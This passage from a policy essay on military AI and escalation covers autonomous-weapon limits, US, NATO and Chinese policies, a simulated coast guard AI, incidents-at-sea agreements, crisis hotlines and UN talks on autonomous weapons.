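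Some games involve military AI but have little to do with AI advice or with escalation by automated weapons. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, compared remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in small ground battles. The experiments tested how well the vehicles fought, not whether using them would widen a war.

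*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which people from NATO countries played against an AI-run Russian team. The organisers wanted to see how well an off-the-shelf model could play an opponent. Such a model could be useful for training, but a convincing performance would not prove that the model could predict the Kremlin's decisions.

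Jensen and colleagues' results show why such predictions should be treated with caution. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy, or it may reflect assumptions in the training texts, and the study could not distinguish between the two.

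Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that abstract games between models are a poor guide to real escalation. Both are right about wars that people control. But if leaders start to rely on AI advice, the models' behaviour will become part of how governments decide, so it will be worth studying.

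Findings about the advice language models give would also matter for automated weapons if a model helped write their response rules. A staff officer might ask a model how many drones to launch for each one detected, or when to switch a border zone from peacetime to wartime settings. The model might give a different answer if asked again, but once officials approved an answer, the weapons would apply it every time.

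## Rules, technical limits and agreements that could stop escalation

Officials who approve a response rule can restrict what a weapon may do under it, and rival governments can agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. Judging such safeguards involves asking which failure each one addresses, whether it works in the time available, and whether the other side can see or verify it.

A military crisis involving AI can start with a technical failure or with a government's decision to use the technology provocatively, whether or not it realises the danger, according to Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*. Testing can prevent some technical failures, but it won't restrain a government that accepts the risk. A limit on the size of a military response can help in both cases, because it applies however the clash began.

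### Limits built into weapons and orders

| Limit | Main failure it addresses | Does it work in time? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | Misidentification | Only if the person has time and evidence to check | No |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Attacks outside the weapon's task | Yes, because officers set them before launch | Partly, from the range and position of launchers |
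| Cap on the size of a reply | A loop between two systems | Yes | No, although its effects may become visible |
| Automatic pause | A loop, or an attack on civilians | Yes | It can see a lull but not the reason for it |
| Separate authority for firing across a border | A local mistake that becomes an attack on a neighbour | Usually, because most such strikes can wait | Only from past conduct |

Human approval helps most when somebody checks the original evidence. In spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's account, relayed by Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI*, a military analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the cargo,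 then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

CNN's sources were anonymous, and Feng writes for a Chinese state newspaper that has reason to publicise American mistakes. If the account is right, a human check prevented a serious incident, but only after others had accepted the report. The reviewers also had as long as it took to prepare a boarding, while the captain of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds.

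Limits on area, duration and target type avoid this problem because they require no judgement during the attack. An area limit depends on navigation, which an opponent can spoof, so a time limit is a useful backup. If a drone flies at 50 metres per second and its permission to attack expires after ten minutes, it can't attack anything more than 30 kilometres from its launch point, even if false satellite signals have led it off course.

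Rivals can observe some physical limits. An interceptor with a range of 15 kilometres, kept 20 kilometres behind the border, can't hit anything on the other side. Satellite images would show where its launcher was, and wreckage from the interceptor would give a rough idea of its range. Rivals couldn't see a software setting that had the same effect on a longer-range weapon, or on the common launcher that Donahue wanted for EFDI.

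A cap on replies can break a loop in which one country answers each attack with 1.2 times as many drones and the other answers with 1.1 times as many. Suppose the first country's software may launch no more than 30 attack drones before an officer has to renew its permission. It answers the second country's 10 drones with 12 and the next 13 with 16. When the second country launches 17, the first can launch only two more, although it would need about 20 to keep to its ratio. The loop therefore collapses a little over a minute after it began, unless an officer decides to continue.

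A cap on a side's total launches is more dependable than an instruction to match the enemy drone for drone, because decoys can inflate its count of enemy launches but not of its own. But an opponent who knew the cap could use cheap decoys to draw out all 30 launches and then attack. Officers therefore need a quick way to raise the cap, and the cap should exclude interceptors that can't reach the other country.

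An automatic pause gives officers time to find out what has happened. The trading halt of 2010 applied to everyone in the futures market, whereas a country can pause only its own weapons. It could suspend attacks on a neighbour's territory for ten minutes while its interceptors kept firing. The neighbour might still conclude that the launchers were empty, unless the two governments had agreed beforehand on what a pause meant.

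Engineers have also designed software that can pause an attack when it detects passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group. This software is meant to prevent a different failure, the killing of civilians, which could also cause a government to escalate. An opponent could abuse it by displaying the symbols on military targets.

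Firing across a border should require a separate decision because it can usually wait for a phone call, unlike stopping a drone that is minutes from a town. A government that requires the call must accept that a mobile launcher will sometimes escape during the delay.

NATO members give their weapons different permissions. The alliance's data network could attach the rules of each country involved to a target and apply the strictest rules, so that no country's weapons or data would be used in an attack that its own rules forbade. The drawback is that a shared defence would move only as fast as the most cautious ally allowed.

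### What American, NATO and Chinese policies require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons makes some of these limits mandatory. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off.

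Under the directive, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its communications link, it must not select targets that no operator has approved. Senior officials must review many fully autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military needs.

These safeguards are stronger than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" suggests. But the directive was written for individual weapons, and weapons that each comply with it can still trigger each other in a loop. It also doesn't limit the size of a response, and a rival can't check whether American forces follow it.

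The Pentagon also has five broader principles for AI, adopted in 2020. One of them, governability, requires developers to look for unintended consequences in advance and include a way to deactivate a system. President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had reinforced the principles, and the Belfer Center sees his later orders as part of a wider move towards deregulation. Revoking the order did not repeal Directive 3000.09.

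In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability could be the most useful on the eastern flank, because it gives members a reason to label every alert with its origin. The principles do not specify who has to approve an attack or how much time that person should have, so members can accept all six and still set different rules for automatic fire.

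China's defence ministry says relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". Its spokesman Jiang Bin, quoted by the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, warned against letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. His words would fit both a system in which a person approves every shot and one in which a person only switches the weapon on.

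A 2022 Chinese paper for United Nations talks listed features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including the absence of human control throughout a task and the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it had started. Under that definition, a swarm that people could stop might be acceptable to Beijing even if nobody approved its individual attacks. The proposed three-ring island defence could also be acceptable, depending on how its designers let people intervene.

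Policies can also become outdated as software changes. The Belfer Center recommends that armed forces continue to monitor, retest and reapprove AI systems after fielding them. On a border where drones and decoys change every few months, a two-year-old approval is weak evidence of how a system performs today.

### A simulation of encounters at sea

Chinese researchers have tested whether AI could restrain a coast guard ship. Russia's state broadcaster RT reported in *La inesperada apuesta de China por la IA para evitar una escalada* (2026) that AI had cut the rate of dangerous incidents to 0.8 per cent in computer simulations, but the article's summary presented this as a reduction in actual incidents in the South China Sea.

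The study behind the claim appeared on 10 August 2026 in *Command Control & Simulation*, which had published the island-defence plan a month earlier. Sun Shengzhi, a professor at the China Coast Guard Academy, led the study, according to Marine Insight's *Chinese AI System Cuts Simulated Coastguard Weapons-Use Risk From 0.3% To Zero*. In the simulation, a Chinese coast guard vessel protected fishing boats while four to six foreign vessels watched and harassed them. The vessels were supposed to stay at least half a nautical mile apart.

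| Measure | Existing system with fixed rules | New AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a vessel's intentions correctly | 68.5% | 89.6% |
| Vessels came too close | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Chinese vessel used lethal weapons | 0.3% | 0% |

The new system keeps estimating the probability of several intentions, from harmless passage to ramming, whereas the older one treats a vessel as a threat as soon as it crosses a set line. In one run, the new system first estimated a 72 per cent chance that a nearby vessel was just passing through. Three vessels then formed a wedge and approached from different directions. The software raised its estimate of coordinated probing to 68 per cent and selected a water cannon.

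In another run, fishing boats moved away while other vessels approached faster from a different direction. The software flagged a possible trick and kept the coast guard ship where it was. Considering the vessels together addresses a weakness of rules applied to each contact separately.

The reported percentages are hard to interpret. RT mentions dozens of simulations, but Marine Insight gives the 0.3 per cent as a share of scenarios, and a single case in 100 scenarios would already be 1 per cent. Either there were many more runs or the percentage counts something else, such as individual decisions. The number matters because rare events can disappear by chance. If the true rate of weapons use were still 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be:

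0.997³⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

The improvement, even if real, was measured in a simulation that specified the foreign vessels' intentions, so the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. At sea, a militia crew may have mixed intentions or change its mind. An accuracy of 89.6 per cent also means about one judgement in ten is wrong. If the ship fires a water cannon because of such an error, it may injure a fishing crew or damage a Philippine patrol boat.

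The researchers present the system as an aid to commanders, who would still make the decisions. They plan further tests with more complex scenarios and with people and AI working together. The study supports only the claim that, in one simulated setting, software that compared several explanations for a vessel's movements did better than a fixed line on a map.

### Rules for ships that meet

Close approaches between American and Soviet ships were also a problem during the Cold War. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

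Under the agreement, ships keep clear of each other and signal their intentions. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The navies warn of activities that endanger shipping, usually three to five days ahead. They also exchange information about incidents and hold regular reviews.

These rules address misunderstandings between captains, and captains can follow them immediately without calling their capitals. The other side can also check that they are being followed, since a lookout can see where a gun is pointing. But Horowitz credits the agreement with only mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. Its notification rules and information exchanges reduced misunderstandings about the ships in contested waters and the purpose of their movements.

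In 2014, navies from around the western Pacific, including those of China, the United States and the Philippines, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The code recommends safe distances and standard signals, and discourages crews from aiming weapons or fire-control radars at other ships. China and the Southeast Asian states agreed in 2016 to apply it in the South China Sea.

The code is voluntary and covers naval ships and aircraft, while most confrontations around the disputed reefs involve coast guards or militia boats. It also does not stop a captain who wants to take a risk. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near Gaven Reef in the Spratlys, although both navies had signed up to the code and knew how to avoid such an approach.

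The 1972 agreement also doesn't clearly cover uncrewed craft, such as a Triton or a surveillance drone. It defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and disciplined crew, and limits "aircraft" to those with people aboard. Governments can still choose to apply the same courtesies to uncrewed craft.

Programmers could build many of the existing rules into an uncrewed boat. Its software could keep a minimum distance, broadcast a standard warning and refuse to approach a crewed ship head-on. It would also need a rule for groups, since eight boats can surround a ship even if each keeps the minimum distance, as they did in the Chinese search simulation.

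### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz proposes a new agreement for incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum in which governments share information about military systems that use machine learning, particularly those already deployed. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

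The agreement would mainly address accidents that look deliberate. A captain can explain that a sailor steered the wrong way, but a government will find it harder to prove that a software error made an uncrewed boat ram a patrol ship. An explanation might be more believable if both sides had already exchanged information about such systems and had a procedure for reporting failures.

Horowitz's proposal concentrates on notification and information sharing and has no detailed steering rules for uncrewed vessels. Under it, Manila might notify China that uncrewed craft such as the Triton were operating in a general area, without giving their routes. If one hit a Chinese ship, the Philippine Navy might then report whether an operator had been steering and whether the craft had malfunctioned, and China would do the same for its own boats.

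This version already goes beyond an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because the Philippine Navy owns the Tritons. It leaves open when a crew may pick up an uncrewed craft and how quickly they must return it. A useful agreement would have to state both, because China seized an American underwater drone in 2016. It would also need self-defence rules for armed craft, so that a crew trying to lift a drifting boat out of the water knows whether the boat will fire.

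In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre also considered marking systems to show that they are autonomous, and having countries exclude such systems from certain areas. A marking could keep a crew from wasting time on radio calls that nobody will answer, but the crew would also know that an attack would kill nobody on board. Lin-Greenberg's players reacted calmly to the loss of a drone, so that knowledge might make attacks on marked vessels more common.

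No marking can prove how a vessel is being controlled, since the same boat could be under remote control in the morning and steer itself in the afternoon. Horowitz concedes that some uncertainty would always remain because nobody can directly observe autonomy. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. In a crisis, a government may suspect that an apparent accident is the other side testing its reactions, and its own commanders will be less willing to reveal where their uncrewed craft are.

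A boat's conduct is easier to verify than its software. Both sides can observe its distance, speed, lights and radio signals, whether a person or a program controls it. An agreement that regulated these would avoid arguments about what counts as autonomous, but neither side would learn from it how the boat would react if someone fired at it.

### Whether anyone answers the phone

Hotlines are too slow to use while a missile is incoming. The captain of the USS *Mason* had only seconds to respond and could not have called anyone in Yemen. But a call within an hour could explain why the shot was fired and prevent a larger reply. Hotlines are therefore most useful for decisions that governments have not left to automatic rules.

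China and the United States have had an agreement on maritime military consultations since 1998, and in 2014 they added understandings on safe encounters and on notifying each other of major military activities. But China has stopped communicating through such channels during political disputes. According to Lawfare, Beijing cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, Chinese officials did not answer calls from the US defence secretary.

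The silence was probably deliberate. Lawfare reports that senior American officials think China uses risky manoeuvres and closed communication channels to pressure the United States into changing its lawful military operations. On this view, a dependable hotline would remove some of that pressure by making American patrols safer. Better equipment won't make the hotline dependable if China benefits from keeping the United States uncertain.

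The US and Chinese militaries restored contacts in late 2023 and resumed maritime safety talks in April 2024. At the Xiangshan Forum in September 2026, China's main defence conference, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for security dialogues on AI and for shared rules and risk assessments, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*. The United States sent a Pentagon official responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia policy. The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (2026) reported that the two countries still disagreed on how to control military AI.

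Days later, on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a new channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

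A government could use the channel to report that one of its military systems has malfunctioned, which could help with the failure that Horowitz's proposal addresses. The channel would need to reach officers who can stop ships and aircraft, as well as officials who deal with AI companies. According to an essay published by China-US Focus, faster AI-assisted decisions and joint strikes make loss of control more likely where China and the United States lack effective crisis communication. Speed also makes the channel's details more important, including who is on duty overnight and whether that person may order a pause.

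Some clashes in the South China Sea involve China and the Philippines but not the United States. The two countries agreed on a hotline in January 2023, but that August Philippine officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for several hours while Chinese ships were using water cannon near Second Thomas Shoal. The two governments agreed on new lines of communication in July 2024, including one between representatives of their leaders.

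The political channel is in worse condition on the eastern flank. The NATO-Russia Council, which the two sides set up in 2002 for regular consultation, last met in January 2022, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In October 2021, NATO had expelled eight members of Russia's mission, and Russia then suspended the mission and closed NATO's offices in Moscow.

Military contacts have been more durable. American and Russian forces opened a telephone line in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes around Ukraine. In February 2026 US European Command announced that the two countries would restore a high-level military dialogue that had stopped in late 2021. General Grynkewich leads both that command and NATO's forces in Europe. He could therefore use an American channel to discuss an incident involving the alliance, though smaller allies would have to trust him to represent them.

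Local warnings can work even when political relations are poor. Belarusian officials warned their Lithuanian counterparts of approaching objects on the November night when a drone crossed Lithuania. When a drone is slow, such a warning arrives early enough to help, and the defenders can check it against their own radar. They can't rely on it alone, because a hostile government could use a false warning to hide an attack or to learn how the defence reacts.

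Older European agreements rely on measures that are poorly suited to automated forces. The Vienna Document of 2011 requires governments to notify one another of large exercises, usually 42 days ahead, with thresholds based on numbers of soldiers, tanks and other conventional forces. Russia stopped taking part in its exchange of military data in 2023. Even if Russia participated fully, an exercise with thousands of drones and few soldiers could stay below the thresholds.

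### Nuclear launches and the United Nations talks

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement addresses automatic nuclear launch, the most dangerous kind of automated response. It also serves both governments' interests, since neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

The statement is a political commitment with no inspections. It does not prevent AI from sorting early-warning data or advising leaders, and does not cover a conventional missile fired at a nuclear-capable launcher. Horowitz notes that Britain and France have made similar commitments to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. He suggests countries could agree to keep a human in the loop for every nuclear launch, even if they use AI to recognise missile launches. The states most afraid of losing their leaders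 in a first strike would be the least willing to sign such an agreement.

Governments have discussed conventional autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. In 2019 a group of government experts endorsed principles that include human supervision and the application of the laws of war. The group has considered a binding treaty, a political declaration, changes to existing law and leaving the law as it is, but governments have not agreed on any of them.

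In December 2025, the Belfer Center counted 129 countries in favour of a binding agreement, 12 opposed and 54 that had not declared a position. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and India. China supported an agreement but says negotiations should begin when conditions are ripe. It abstained that month on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

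The expert group had until a review conference in November 2026 to settle on elements of a possible agreement. Decisions there require consensus, so a single government can block them. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, told an audience in Beijing in the summer that a global convention was unrealistic in the current political climate (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

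Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it. It could stop a dangerous capability before armed forces depend on it, but it would work only if outsiders could detect when a threshold was crossed. They might notice a test of a thousand drones flying together, but a software update that lets those drones select their own targets could leave no visible trace.

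Even without perfect verification, a treaty could be useful by making exports harder, giving officers a legal reason to refuse an order and requiring governments to review new weapons. But those effects take years and would not help an officer already facing an incoming swarm.

### Would limits favour a faster opponent?

Many officers worry that any limit on automation will help an opponent who ignores it. Robert Work raised this concern when he asked about rivals whose machines decide faster but worse. The Belfer Center study group recommends AI whose decisions people can understand, but acknowledges that a country adopting such systems alone might think it was falling behind. It therefore wants arms control agreements to require them.

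How much a limit delays the response depends on the attack. In the example of a drone heading for a Lithuanian town, a ten-second human check would bring the point of interception about 300 metres closer, from 7.8 kilometres away to 7.5. That small loss of distance is worth accepting for a chance to notice an airliner. One officer would not have time to check each of 40 drones this way, but could approve the interception of the whole group at once, at the risk of including something harmless.

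Other limits, such as a cap on attack drones or a separate decision for strikes across the border, do not slow the defence at all because interceptors can still fire freely. The defender may miss a chance to destroy a launcher before it moves, which could be a serious loss in a full-scale war. But a government can lift the limits once it knows it is at war.

Reacting quickly also hurts a force militarily when the machine is wrong. In 2003, Patriot crews reacted quickly and killed allied aircrew. A force that shoots down its own aircraft, or wastes interceptors on balloons, gains nothing from being faster than its opponent. This should persuade even commanders with no interest in arms control, though it is as much an argument for reliable automation as for human approval.

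An opponent must know about a limit to be reassured by it, but that knowledge may also help it plan an attack. If NATO announced that a border battery would launch no more than 30 attack drones without new permission, Russia would know how many decoys to send to use up the limit. NATO could disclose that a limit exists without giving the number, and say that it does not apply to interceptors. Russia would then learn something about NATO's intentions, but would have to trust that the limit exists.

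Sharing safety techniques has a similar drawback. Horowitz warns that it might reveal a country's capabilities or make a rival's AI more reliable and therefore more effective. He thinks the easiest measures to share would resemble the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because those improve safety without making the weapon more powerful. He admits it is unclear how this could work for AI. A better method for testing software, for instance, would help a rival both avoid accidents and hit its targets.

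The objection is strongest for a massive surprise attack, when defenders may lose their launchers before anyone can lift a limit. Planners can reduce that danger by spreading out the launchers and authorizing local commanders to destroy whatever has crossed the border. The objection is much weaker for a lone drone, a collision at sea or an unanswered radio call, where waiting a few minutes rarely gives an opponent a decisive advantage.
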